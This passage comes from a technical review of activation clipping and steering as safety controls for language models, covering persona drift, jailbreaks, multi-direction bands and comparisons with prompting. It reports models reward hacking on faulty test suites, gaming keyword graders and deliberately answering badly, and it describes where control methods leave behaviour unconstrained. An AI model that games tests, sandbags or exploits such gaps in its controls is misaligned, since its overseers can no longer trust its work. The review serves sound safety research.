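It is hard to dispute that the clipped answers were better than the originals. The researchers do not claim that these answers were the best possible, and they leave to others the question of how a model should respond to someone at risk.

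The replay shows how the clipped model answers an escalating series of messages, but not how the conversation would have gone, because the user's messages are fixed. Fixing them makes the two versions easier to compare, but a user who originally received encouragement goes on sending messages written in response to it, even after the clipped model has urged caution. A real user might have calmed down, argued harder or left for another chatbot.

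The replay also combines two effects, because by the last turn clipping has changed both the current answer and all the earlier answers the model reads as context. A model that has been cautious for ten turns may stay cautious without further clipping. Applying clipping only during the final answer, after the original conversation, would show how well clipping works once a model has drifted.

The conversations were also chosen to illustrate bad behaviour. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some would probably have been less harmful if rerun without clipping. Comparing several runs with and without clipping would be fairer. Lu and colleagues also describe the final settings as validated on these case studies. If they would have rejected settings that failed on them, the conversations are not a fully independent test.

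Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for studying the inside of language models, released a demonstration that lets people chat with a standard model and an activation-capped one. Users can react to the models' replies, but measuring the effect on users would require a trial with many of them.

### Other models and independent checks

All three models in the study are *dense*, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights at a time. None of the three reasoned before answering, because the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. The researchers acknowledge that none was a frontier model even at the time of the study. Long reasoning gives a model much more text in which its character could change or recover, so a floor could have a larger or smaller effect there. The reward-hacking experiments by Meek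 and colleagues show that clipping can work during reasoning, but they used a different direction for a different purpose.

Lu and colleagues also presented the study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The central claims about drift and clipping are the same in the conference abstract as in the January version.

Independent work so far supports the axis better than it supports the clipping results. Yoo and colleagues reproduced the axis but tested only additive steering along it. Ding and colleagues ran a small experiment with the published axis for Qwen 3 32B. They measured how far a real coding session had lowered the projection onto it, then added 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that amount back along the axis at every token.

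The projection recovered as intended, but the answers did not become more assistant-like, and their score fell by 0.24 points on the 3-point scale. The decline could be due to chance, since the researchers tested only four steering strengths, and they did not check whether steering had made the text less fluent. They also steered only at layer 32, while activation capping in Qwen acts on layers 46–53, so a floor at the later layers might have worked better.

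## Does bounding one coordinate bound behaviour?

Just after clipping, the activation's projection is inside the band. This is a mathematical guarantee for every token and layer that the software treats. That the model then behaves acceptably is an empirical claim, and it does not follow from the formula. The strongest argument for clipping connects the two with five premises:

1. The projection tracks the behaviour.
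2. Changing the projection changes the behaviour.
3. No other component of the activation carries the behaviour.
4. Later computation does not restore the behaviour.
5. The same direction works in new contexts.

If all five premises held exactly, bounding the projection would also bound the behaviour. But in the jailbreak test of activation capping, about 40% of the harmful answers remained with the floor in force, so at least one premise does not hold exactly. Clipping can still be useful if the premises hold roughly, so it matters how badly each one fails and whether changing the method would help.

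### How well the projection predicts harm

Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, and measured each response's projection on the Assistant Axis. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions. Openings with lower projections led to more harmful answers (r between 0.39 and 0.52).

The square of a correlation, r², is the share of the variance that a straight-line prediction accounts for. Here r² is between 0.15 and 0.27, so such a prediction from the projection leaves 73% to 85% of the variance in harm between openings unexplained. Knowing the projection multiplies the typical prediction error by √(1 − r²), which makes it only 8% to 15% smaller.

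One reason is that characters equally far from the assistant can differ greatly in how harmful they are. The angel and the demon had similar projections, but the demon led to more harmful answers.

A floor can work without a high correlation, however, as long as high projections are safe, whether or not low ones are dangerous. Suppose half of the roles have high projections and never lead to harm. The other half have low projections, and half of those are angels that do no harm, while the rest are demons that give harmful answers 60% of the time. The correlation is then only 0.58, although a high projection rules out harm. The real data look somewhat like this, since openings at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

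But those openings reached the assistant end without any editing, whereas clipping moves an activation there and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Suppose v = (1, 0), the angel is at (−5, 3) and the demon is at (−5, −3). A floor of 10 moves them to (10, 3) and (10, −3). They are as far apart as before, so whatever made the demon more harmful may survive.

*Persona Non Grata* (2026) gives evidence that how a model is given a trait can matter a great deal. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a highly conscientious and agreeable persona, either with a prompt or by additive steering, and adjusted the steering until the persona was equally strong in answers to harmless prompts. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 3.8% of the time with the prompt and 81.8% of the time with steering. Another persona did not show this pattern, so the result is not a general rule, but it is a good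 reason not to infer safety from a trait's strength.

Projections track behaviour better when the direction represents the unwanted behaviour itself. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), projections on an "evil" direction rose and fell with how evil a specially trained model's answers were. Successful persona jailbreaks also had much higher projections than failed direct harmful requests, but this is weaker evidence because the two groups differ both in whether they used a persona and in whether they succeeded.

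### How much a correction of natural size achieves

Lu and colleagues' additive steering experiments show that moving activations along the Assistant Axis can change behaviour, but not that a small correction at one layer is enough. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* gives a reason to doubt that it is.

The researchers gave a Llama model ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. They also made a version with the translations shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They gave a Qwen model similar prompts about turning verbs into the past tense. They then edited the last token's activation in the shuffled version to try to make the model do the task. In some runs they copied in the activation from the unshuffled prompt, and in others they added a steering vector.

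| Edit to the last prompt token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copying at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Copying at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

*Gain in the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the gain in the first row. Averages over 64 prompts per model.*

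At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors changed the answers, but they were far longer than any change the task itself produced at that layer.

This result suggests that clipping at a single layer may have little effect. Clipping moves an activation only to the edge of the band, so its corrections are usually of natural size, and even copying in the natural activation itself at one layer had almost no effect. Clipping at several layers might work better. Copying at every remaining layer produced the right answer for all 64 prompts, and activation capping similarly corrects 8 or 16 layers in a row. The single-layer result may also be too pessimistic, because this experiment edited only the last token, whereas clipping applies to every token.

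Another reply is that a small edit can be enough to change behaviour if later layers use the edited component. The same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a hidden bit through a series of moves, writing down the state after each move. They then flipped the bit in the activation but left the written text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. The effect needed only one or two of the activation's 3,584 dimensions.

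So bounding one coordinate can work very well in principle. But the researchers had trained this model to write the state out explicitly, which gave later layers a clear place to read it from. There may be no such place for a persona.

### Different directions can have the same effect

Even a successful steering experiment does not identify the direction that the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show this with a first-order argument. Adding a small multiple αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately

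αJv,

where J is a matrix of the scores' sensitivities to each entry of the activation. If a direction n has no effect on the output, then Jn = 0 and

J(v + n) = Jv.

The vectors v and v + n therefore produce the same output to this approximation, so no test of the steered model's behaviour can distinguish them.

The problem is more serious for clipping than for additive steering, because clipping also uses the direction to decide which activations need correcting. Suppose that the output depends only on the first entry of the activation, so (1, 0) is the direction that matters. Steering along v′ = (0.71, 0.71) would change the behaviour too, so someone might choose it and set a floor of 2:

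- The activation (0, 4) has a projection of 2.83 on v′, so clipping leaves it alone, although its first entry is 0.
- The activation (3, −4) has a projection of −0.71, so clipping raises its first entry from 3 to 4.9, although it was already above 2.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five traits such as politeness and formality. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and compared the steered answers. The measured trait changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they consider negligible.

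The added vectors did change the models' next-token scores, though. In a separate test, with the added vectors scaled to the steering vector's length, these scores changed by 54–84% as much as under the original steering in Llama, and by 85–105% as much in Qwen. The answers therefore probably differed in ways that the trait classifiers did not measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath claim only that successful steering is poor evidence for what a direction represents, not that steering fails.

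One response is to learn a direction for the intended purpose instead of computing a difference in means. Tan, Le and Williams-King did this in *Activation Flow* (2026) for models that deliberately answered test questions badly. They used 40 questions with correct answers to learn a direction at one layer, then held the projection along it at a fixed value. Average accuracy on new questions across six such models rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 92% for the honest versions. The learned directions also worked in two models where the difference in means had failed.

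This supports learning the direction but weakens the case for bounding only one. The learned directions were almost perpendicular to the differences in means, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05, and in several models both kinds of direction could restore the correct answers. With that cosine, a correction of 10 along one direction moves the projection on the other by only 0.5, so a band on one would leave the other almost unconstrained.

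### Activations that no prompt produces

Clipping might also create activations that the model never produces by itself, and its response to those is harder to predict. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that additive steering almost surely does this. Only a finite number of prompts fit into a model's context, so they produce only a finite number of activations in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of them will almost never produce exactly another.

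The proof covers adding a fixed vector, but a similar argument works for clipping. A clipped activation has a projection of exactly a or b. The set of natural activations is finite and so has finitely many projections, and a threshold chosen at random from a continuous range will almost surely match none of them.

Whether the edited activation matches any prompt matters less than how far it is from natural activations. Adding a billionth of a steering vector would also produce an activation that matches no prompt, but it would hardly change the model's answer. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of distance to future work.

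The experiments used ten prompts for each kind of steering on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations succeeded with ordinary activations but found no match for steered ones. When it was made to choose the nearest tokens, it usually returned the original prompt. Steering had therefore moved the activations away from the original ones, but not to those of a different request.

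The best reply to this objection is that clipping makes small, selective edits. But it can still create unusual combinations of components, as with the demon at (10, −3), and a floor far above an activation's normal range makes large corrections. Clipping activations at earlier tokens can also change later activations that aren't clipped themselves. Measuring the distance from clipped activations to their nearest natural neighbours would be more informative than proving that the distance is not zero.

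### What the other components carry

A component's variance measures how much it changes, not how much it affects the answer. If topic has a standard deviation of 10 and willingness to refuse has a standard deviation of 1, refusal accounts for about 1% of their combined variance, yet it may decide whether the model helps. Lu and colleagues' persona components explain only 19.4% to 33.6% of activation variance, but we can't infer from this that other components strongly affect behaviour, because most of the remaining variance could be harmless.

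Removing components and observing the behaviour is a better test. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions they needed to control refusal in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguished between refusals that come from safety training and refusals in general, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request.

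For each kind of refusal, they extracted sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions from 200 pairs of contrasting examples, using three standard methods. They added the directions to make the models refuse 50 harmless questions, and erased them to stop the models refusing in four settings with 50 questions each. One direction was enough to control refusals from safety training, and more added little. Even five did not reliably control general refusals. Erasing these directions had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent.

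"I can't help with that" can therefore depend on one direction in one situation and a much more complicated set of components in another. Wang and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, and a better method might find five directions that work. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that one coordinate is enough for a behaviour because it was enough for a similar-looking one.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) test clipping directly in *Social Priors*. They trained copies of Qwen 3 32B on invented articles about how people use AI. The articles for one copy described users who mostly want to help others, and those for another described users who mostly want to exploit others.

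The training changed how the models treated people. The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of ordinary requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In a game where it could send up to $10 to a partner, it sent $0.08 to a person who had previously kept nearly everything and $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

Kumar and colleagues then clipped the models' activations along the Assistant Axis to test whether persona drift explained these differences. The gaps in belief and trust mostly remained, probably because a model can be fully in character as an assistant and still believe that its users are dishonest. This does not count against using activation capping for persona drift, the problem it was designed to correct, but it does show that keeping the persona in range leaves important behaviour unconstrained.

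### Several bands at once

If several components carry the behaviour, one can give each its own band. With unit directions v₁, …, v_k, the permitted activations satisfy

aᵢ ≤ vᵢ · h ≤ bᵢ for every i from 1 to k.

Each condition defines a slab, and an activation must lie in all k slabs, so the permitted region is their intersection. In three dimensions, three perpendicular slabs, each bounded on both sides, intersect in a rectangular box.

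If the directions are all perpendicular, clipping along one does not change the projection on another. One can clip along them in any order, and the result is the nearest point of the intersection. If they are not perpendicular, moving an activation by c along v₂ also changes its projection on v₁ by

c(v₁ · v₂),

which can push it out of a band that it had just entered.

For example, take v₁ = (1, 0) with a cap of 2, v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with a floor of 5, and h = (4, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.6.

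1. Clipping along v₁ lowers its projection from 4 to 2 and gives (2, 1).
2. The projection on v₂ is now 2, which is 3 below its floor. Clipping adds 3v₂ = (1.8, 2.4) and gives (3.8, 3.4).
3. The projection on v₁ is now 3.8, above its cap again.

Repeating both steps reduces the excess over the cap. In this example, each round multiplies the excess by 0.6² = 0.36, so it falls from 1.8 to 0.65 and then to 0.23. The activation approaches (2, 4.75), which satisfies both limits. In general, repeated clipping approaches a permitted point if one exists, though not always the one nearest the original activation.

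To find the nearest point directly, one minimises ‖x − h‖² over all x in the intersection. If it is already clear which edges the activation should end up on, this has a simple solution. Let V be a matrix with the corresponding directions as rows, and let c list the required changes in projection. If the directions are linearly independent, the shortest move is

δ = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹c.

In the example, the projections must change by −2 and 1.8, and the formula gives δ = (−2, 3.75), which reaches (2, 4.75) in one step. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of matrix to erase several directions at once. Erasure sets every projection to zero, so they don't need to work out which limits apply.

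If the steering directions are linearly independent, at least one point satisfies all the bands, but it can be far from the original activation. If one projection must rise by 1 and another must fall by 1, the shortest move that does both has length √(2/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This length is about 1.4 when the directions are perpendicular and 6.3 when the cosine is 0.95. Nearly parallel directions with conflicting bands can therefore cause large corrections even when each projection is only slightly out of range.

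More bands also alter more normal text. If five bands each independently alter 5% of normal tokens, together they alter about 23%. Five bands in an activation with 4,096 dimensions still leave 4,091 dimensions unbounded. Adding directions is worthwhile if tests show that they carry the behaviour, but clipping along them cannot limit everything the model represents.

### Whether the model returns to its earlier behaviour

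Clipping at several layers makes it harder for later layers to undo the change, but a model can also recover by reading its own text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models simple questions while steering them towards unrelated topics at every generated token. In 3.8% of 4,877 answers, Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself, with words such as "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a better answer while the steering continued. Smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of answers. Telling the 70B model to get back on track whenever it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. These figures include only explicit corrections, so they may miss quieter recoveries.

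Much of this seems to come from the text the model reads. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. A clipped model can likewise still read a jailbreak prompt that tells it to play a criminal, and it might return to that role later in a long answer.

This concern is reasonable, but the experiment probably overstates it for clipping. McKenzie and colleagues chose the steering strength to make the first attempts bad, averaging about 30 out of 100, so the model had an obvious mistake to notice. An answer that recommends a boycott instead of sabotage is still on topic and gives the model less reason to start again. The direct test would be to clip activations throughout long role-play conversations and check whether harmful answers become more common in later turns.

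### Whether the direction works elsewhere

There is some evidence that persona directions remain useful on new kinds of text. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) computed directions from prompts that asked a model to play honest, deceptive, sycophantic and similar characters. They trained classifiers to detect harmful behaviour from either the full activation or only its projections onto the main persona directions. Across ten datasets, the classifiers trained only on the projections generalised better. Discarding the rest of the activation seems to have removed features that correlated with the behaviour in the training examples but not elsewhere.

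This supports choosing several persona directions over a single narrow one, although it concerns detection rather than control. On control, Wang and colleagues found that the directions that suppressed refusals from safety training did little to suppress general refusals in the same two models. The Assistant Axis and the default position along it also change between languages.

A direction that passed every test in one setting can therefore fail in another, and the failure will not be visible in the projection, because clipping keeps the projection inside the band either way. Anyone who moves a clipped model to a new task has to test its answers there rather than rely on monitoring the projection.

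## Clipping compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to clipping is a prompt that tells the model how to behave. A prompt needs no steering direction, calibration or access to activations, so clipping is only worth using if it does something a prompt can't. One experiment, on reward hacking, compares the two methods on the same tasks. Others compare prompts with related kinds of steering, or test how well reminders counter drift.

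### How each method affects the answer

A prompt turns into activations like any other text, and later tokens read those activations through attention. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start from the standard formula for this step. Each attention head, one of several units that do this reading in parallel, gives every available token j a score s_j and outputs the weighted average

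Σ exp(s_j) x_j / Σ exp(s_j),

where x_j is the information it takes from token j.

The attention weights add up to a fixed total, so a prompt's share shrinks as other text is added. If a system prompt has 500 tokens and all tokens get the same score, the prompt has half of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.6% in one of 80,000. To keep half of the weight in the longer context, its tokens would need scores about 5 higher than the rest, since exp(5) is roughly 150. Models learn to attend more to instructions, so the real decline is less steep, but the formula does not prevent it.

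Other text can also contradict the prompt, and the outcome then depends on how the model interprets both. This is often an advantage, because a rule such as "give medication doses only to pharmacists" works only if the model weighs it against what the user has said.

With clipping, the projection is inside the band just after the edit, whether the context has 1,000 tokens or 80,000 and whatever the user wrote. The text still affects all the other components of the activation, but clipping can't account for an exception unless the exception changes the projection.

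Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition and with the rest of the context held fixed, adding one token to a prompt has the same effect on one head's output as adding a suitable vector r to the activation of an existing token. The same r also works for some other later tokens, and the error for the remaining ones grows at most in proportion to their distance from that set. The match is generally harder to preserve for prompts with more tokens.

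A prompt acts somewhat like an edit to the activations, but that edit, r, can point in any direction and depends on the context. Clipping can only move an activation along v, and the activation's projection onto v determines how far, so in general clipping can't reproduce the effect of even a single prompt token.

### Access, cost and revision

| | Prompting | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to add text | Software that can edit activations during generation |
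| What it can express | Anything the model understands, including conditions and exceptions | Limits on a quantity that the model represents along a known direction |
| What people can inspect | The wording of the rule | The projection and every correction |
| What remains unclear | How the model applies the rule | What else the direction represents |
| Running cost | Extra tokens | A little arithmetic per token and layer |
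| Revision | Edit the text and test again | Recalibrate the band, or find a new direction, and test again |

The choice between clipping and prompting often depends on who has access to the model's activations. A company that uses someone else's model through an API can write a prompt but usually can't clip activations. The model's provider can do both.

Clipping takes very little computation. For an activation with 5,000 entries, the dot product and the correction need about 20,000 arithmetic operations per layer, while a dense model with 27 billion weights performs about 54 billion operations for each token. The engineering needed to insert the edit into fast software is a larger burden than the computation.

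A prompt can add more computation than its length suggests. In the reward-hacking experiment, Meek and colleagues used written rules of about 500 words, around 1% of a typical 80,000-token transcript. However, the rules also required the model to check its approach against them before writing code and after every failed test, which adds reasoning throughout the task.

Revising a prompt can be as simple as changing a sentence, whereas clipping a new behaviour requires new examples of it. Meek and colleagues had 103 transcripts, which at about three hours each represent roughly 310 hours on a high-end GPU. Testing takes the same amount of compute for both methods, though, at about 180 GPU-hours for sixty runs.

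A prompt can be read directly, but some steering directions can also be interpreted to a degree. Meek and colleagues used the J-lens to list the words that each direction most strongly promotes. One end of their hacking direction promoted "trick" and "disguised", while the other promoted Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct". The directions they found by optimisation promoted mostly numbers, code fragments and unrelated words. One of these produced the best results in the experiment, so an effective direction can be much harder to understand than a written rule.

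### The reward-hacking experiment

Meek and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests. A test file might require two different outputs for the same input, so no program can pass without cheating. The model could cheat, for example, by writing a function that tracks earlier calls and changes its output. It had up to 120 turns to write code, run it and submit solutions.

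The test set had 30 tasks, ten of which the model had hacked in earlier runs. Each method had two attempts per task, for a total of 60 runs. Each method also had 60 runs on the original tasks with correct tests, to check whether the model could still program.

The written specification came at the end of the system prompt. Under its nine principles, the model should not use tricks such as hard-coded answers, should report impossible tests, and should disregard any pressure or instruction to cheat. The specification is a demanding baseline for clipping because it describes almost exactly the situation in the test.

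Meek and colleagues made their main steering direction in three steps:

1. Another model, GLM-5, labelled the sentences in which Qwen moved towards a hack and those in which it declined to hack.
2. Within each transcript, they subtracted the mean activation of the other reasoning from that of the hacking sentences, then averaged these differences over the transcripts. They did the same for the declining sentences.
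3. They scaled both directions to unit length, subtracted the declining direction from the hacking direction, and scaled the result to unit length again.

Comparing sentences within one transcript cancels much of the task's subject. The two directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because the model tends to hack or decline when it is about to finish. The third step removes this common part, since two unit vectors x and y always satisfy

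(x − y) · (x + y) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The final direction has a cosine of 0.57 with the hacking direction and −0.57 with the declining direction. A projection onto it can therefore be high because the reasoning resembles hacking or because it shows little sign of declining, and a cap lowers the projection in either case.

They compared this direction with two other kinds. For the *optimised directions*, they took 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack. They trained a vector to make these sentences less likely and six honest alternatives more likely, such as resolving to submit an honest attempt if the task was impossible. For the *rules direction*, they ran the model with the written specification and compared the reasoning that cited it with the reasoning that didn't. They then steered along the rules direction without the specification in the prompt.

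| Method | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% (18–37) | 60% | 75% (65–83) |
| Written specification | 2% (0–7) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, cap at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% | 77% (67–84) |
| Hacking direction, subtract 2 | 3% (1–10) | 80% | 72% (61–80) |
| Optimised direction, cap at −8 | 2% (0–7) | 75% | 63% (53–73) |
| Optimised direction, add 16 | 0% (0–4) | 92% | 82% (72–88) |
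| Rules direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% (5–18) | 58% | 73% (63–82) |
| Rules direction, add 8 | 3% (1–10) | 80% | 72% (61–80) |

*Selected results from Meek and colleagues, with 90% intervals in brackets. An honest submission follows the task's description although it fails the faulty tests. Some runs ended in neither a hack nor an honest submission.*

The cap clearly reduced hacking. Its interval lies entirely below the unsteered model's, and the hacking rate fell as the cap became stricter, from 10% with a cap at 0 to 5% at −4, 3% at −8, and 0% at both −12 and −16. This consistent trend is more convincing than any single row of the table. Solve rates stayed between 72% and 77% across these settings.

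### Why the best methods cannot be ranked

The model hacked in two of 60 runs (3%) with the cap at −8 and in one of 60 (2%) with the specification, and the solve rates were identical. It never hacked with the best optimised addition, but if the addition and the cap were equally good at preventing hacks, both hacks would still fall in the same arm about half of the time by chance.

Even the published intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the two attempts at each task were independent. If both attempts always ended the same way, there would be only 30 independent results, and the upper limit for a method with no observed hacks would rise from 4% to 8%.

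Distinguishing a true rate of 3.3% from one of 1.7% would take about 1,400 independent runs per method, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. At three hours each, that is more than 4,000 GPU-hours per method. The comparison would need fewer runs if it used more tasks that the unsteered model often hacks, because tasks it never hacks can't show which method prevents hacking better.

The 82% solve rate for the best addition isn't good evidence of improved programming either. The same direction gave 77% at strength 12 and 72% at strength 20, so the peak in between looks like luck. Meek and colleagues tried 20 steering settings but only one specification, so steering had many more chances to produce a high solve rate.

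The floor looks weaker than the other methods in the table, although its interval slightly overlaps the specification's. Hacking fell from 27% to 10%, but honest submissions didn't increase. Adding along the same direction lowered hacking to 3%. The floor may be weaker simply because, at 16.5, it leaves unchanged many tokens that needed steering. Another possible explanation is that the rules direction makes the model reason as if it had rules in mind without supplying the rules, which only the prompt can do, but this wouldn't explain why addition worked better than the floor.

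Preventing a hack also does not always produce an honest submission. With the cap at −8, the hacking rate fell by 23 percentage points, but the rate of honest submissions rose by only 12. The share of runs that ended in neither, including those in which the model never submitted anything, rose from 13% to 25%. This share was 20% with the specification and 8% when 16 was added along the optimised direction. The sample is small, but a future comparison should report all three outcomes.

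Clipping does not necessarily preserve a model's abilities, even though it leaves most tokens unedited. The model solved 66% of the original tasks across the three caps on an optimised direction, compared with 77% across the three optimised additions. Each figure averages 180 runs on the same 30 tasks. The two directions came from separate training runs, so the difference may be due to the directions rather than the operations.

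### How large the interventions were

Meek and colleagues give three reasons for preferring clipping to addition. Small edits are less likely to push activations away from their natural range, editing only some tokens gives fewer chances for a mistake, and a bounded projection makes the model's behaviour easier to predict. The second reason matters most in long tasks. If each edited token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious mistake, editing all 80,000 tokens in a transcript would cause at least one in 55% of transcripts, compared with 4% if only 5% of the tokens were edited.

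They measured the size of each intervention on five runs as the average Mahalanobis length of the correction per token. They conclude that clipping disturbs activations less than uniform addition does, but they publish the sizes only in a chart, so it is hard to tell by how much.

For two edits along the same direction, however, the covariance matrix cancels out of the comparison, so their sizes are proportional to the average distance each moves the activations. Subtracting 2 from every projection on the hacking direction gave the same 3% hacking rate as the cap at −8. The cap is therefore the smaller intervention only if it lowers projections by less than 2 on average, counting unaltered tokens as zero. The stricter caps necessarily make larger corrections to the same activations.

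Solve rates were 72–77% with caps on the hacking direction and 70–77% with subtraction along it, so the expected benefit of smaller edits is not clear. Clipping may have an advantage that only a larger test could detect, but on this evidence subtraction is about as good and simpler to implement.

### The test with a conflicting instruction

Adding a user instruction that conflicted with the specification removed most of the prompt's benefit. This is a weakness of a text-based safeguard, and Meek and colleagues see it as a reason to use steering as well. But they tested the conflicting instruction only on the model with the specification, not on a clipped model, so the experiment does not show that clipping is more robust.

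There was also no unsteered model with the same instruction, so we can't tell how much the instruction weakened the specification and how much it encouraged hacking by itself.

Clipping might well hold up better, because the cap applies whatever the user writes. But it might also fail in a new way if the user asks for the tests to pass at any cost. The hacking direction comes from transcripts in which the model was breaking the rules, and the J-lens associates it with words such as "trick". Given that request, the model may no longer represent its shortcut as a trick, so the projection could stay below the cap while the model writes the same code. Running the capped model with the conflicting instruction and recording both the projections and the hacks would test these possibilities.

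### Transfer to written answers

Meek and colleagues also applied the method to School of Reward Hacks, a collection of mostly written tasks. Each task states how the answer will be graded, and the grading is easy to exploit. For instance, if the score counts certain keywords, the model can repeat them. The researchers chose the thresholds and strengths again for these tasks and tested the methods on 309 of them.

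The researchers also trained some new directions, because the original optimised ones favoured sentences about submitting code honestly, which made little sense for these tasks. The new directions used shorter sentences, such as a resolution not to cheat.

| Method | Hacked | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Original optimised direction, cap at −3 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
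| New optimised direction, cap at −15 | 23% | 74% | 3% |
| New optimised direction, cap at −25 | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| New optimised direction, add 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Rules direction, floor at 40 | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Hacking direction, subtract 24 | 28% | 72% | 1% |

*Selected results from Meek and colleagues. Degenerate answers are empty, cut off or stuck in a loop.*

The methods carried over, but the best cap still left 18% of answers hacked, compared with near zero on programming tasks. Tightening this cap from −15 to −25 reduced hacking by 5 points and raised degenerate answers by the same amount, while the share of good answers stayed at 74%. The stricter cap looks better if judged by the hacking rate alone, but it may only have given users broken answers in place of some dishonest ones.

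Subtraction along the original hacking direction worked with very few degenerate answers, but it needed a strength of 24, compared with 2 to 8 for programming. The direction therefore transferred better than the settings, as with the Assistant Axis across languages. Meek and colleagues report no results for a cap along this direction on the written tasks, although it was the direction used for the 3% result in programming.

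This test also had no prompted arm, so it doesn't show whether clipping generalises better than prompting. The natural comparison would be a prompt with a new specification for written tasks. That would take minutes to draft, while clipping needed 91 examples just to reset its thresholds.

A further test suggests that the hacking direction also affects honesty. The researchers asked the model for short stories in which a character must choose between lying and telling a truth that has bad consequences, and added multiples of the direction while it wrote. Averaged over six stories, the character lied 33% of the time without steering and 56% with the strongest push towards hacking. With the strongest push away from hacking, the character lied 27% of the time, too small a change to be sure of with 120 stories. This is mildly reassuring for a cap, which only pushes away from hacking, but the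 experiment tested addition, not clipping.

### Reminders against persona drift

The case for clipping in long conversations depends partly on how well repeated instructions maintain a persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 turns each. Four models played students with high or moderate ADHD symptoms, talking to a friend about school. Four judge models rated the symptoms from 0 to 54 every four turns.

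Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the character largely disappeared. The researchers tried three kinds of correction and measured how much each slowed the later part of this decline:

| Correction | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 22–27% |
| The full description of the persona again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the behaviours that had changed | 87% |

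For the first two corrections, they compared a fixed schedule with one that intervened only when the ratings had moved far enough from their starting point. The adaptive schedule had no overall advantage. However, it acted only after several turns of drift had accumulated, while clipping corrects each token as the model processes it. Drift was also so strong that the adaptive schedule intervened more often than the fixed one, typically four or five times instead of three. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against clipping, which also waits for a deviation before it acts, and against the finding by Eshraghi and colleagues that choosing tokens by their projection helps.

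The timing of a reminder did matter in another way, because Leins and colleagues inserted each reminder for only one reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about 5 points across the intervals without a reminder and hardly changed across those with one. This exaggerates the difference, since the intervals without a reminder include the steep decline at the start. Even so, it suggests that a temporary reminder wears off quickly.

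In the third correction, a separate model compared each symptom with its initial rating and wrote two to four sentences about what to change in the current situation. A single band can't adapt in this way because it applies the same limits to the same direction at every turn. The 87% figure is probably somewhat inflated, since the instructions targeted the same questionnaire items that the judges scored. The third correction was also the only one that used new information about the conversation, and the researchers didn't test it on a fixed schedule.

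In these conversations the model is supposed to stay in a role, which activation capping is meant to prevent. A prompt can be used to keep a model in a role or out of one. A floor on the Assistant Axis would presumably make the student character fade even faster, and maintaining the character would require clipping along a different direction.

Ding and colleagues tested reminders for the assistant persona itself, using their copies of long coding sessions. Their reminder, about 78 tokens long, describes the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user, then gives a short example of a properly formatted command. For comparison, they inserted exchanges with the same structure about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres. They ran this test on Claude Sonnet 5 with ten sessions.

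| Text added | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchanges of the same shape (three versions) | 1.90–2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The same instruction twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62 points, so part of the effect comes from interrupting the session with any short, disciplined exchange. Most of the rest comes from the content of the reminder. The reminder's effect also lasted, with scores still near the maximum about 100 messages later, while the effect of repeating the session's original goal faded.

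But the reminder more or less contains the answers to the test. It states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and one of the questions is what kind of code the model finds most beautiful. A model could score 3 just by following the latest instruction, even if it had not returned to its usual character.

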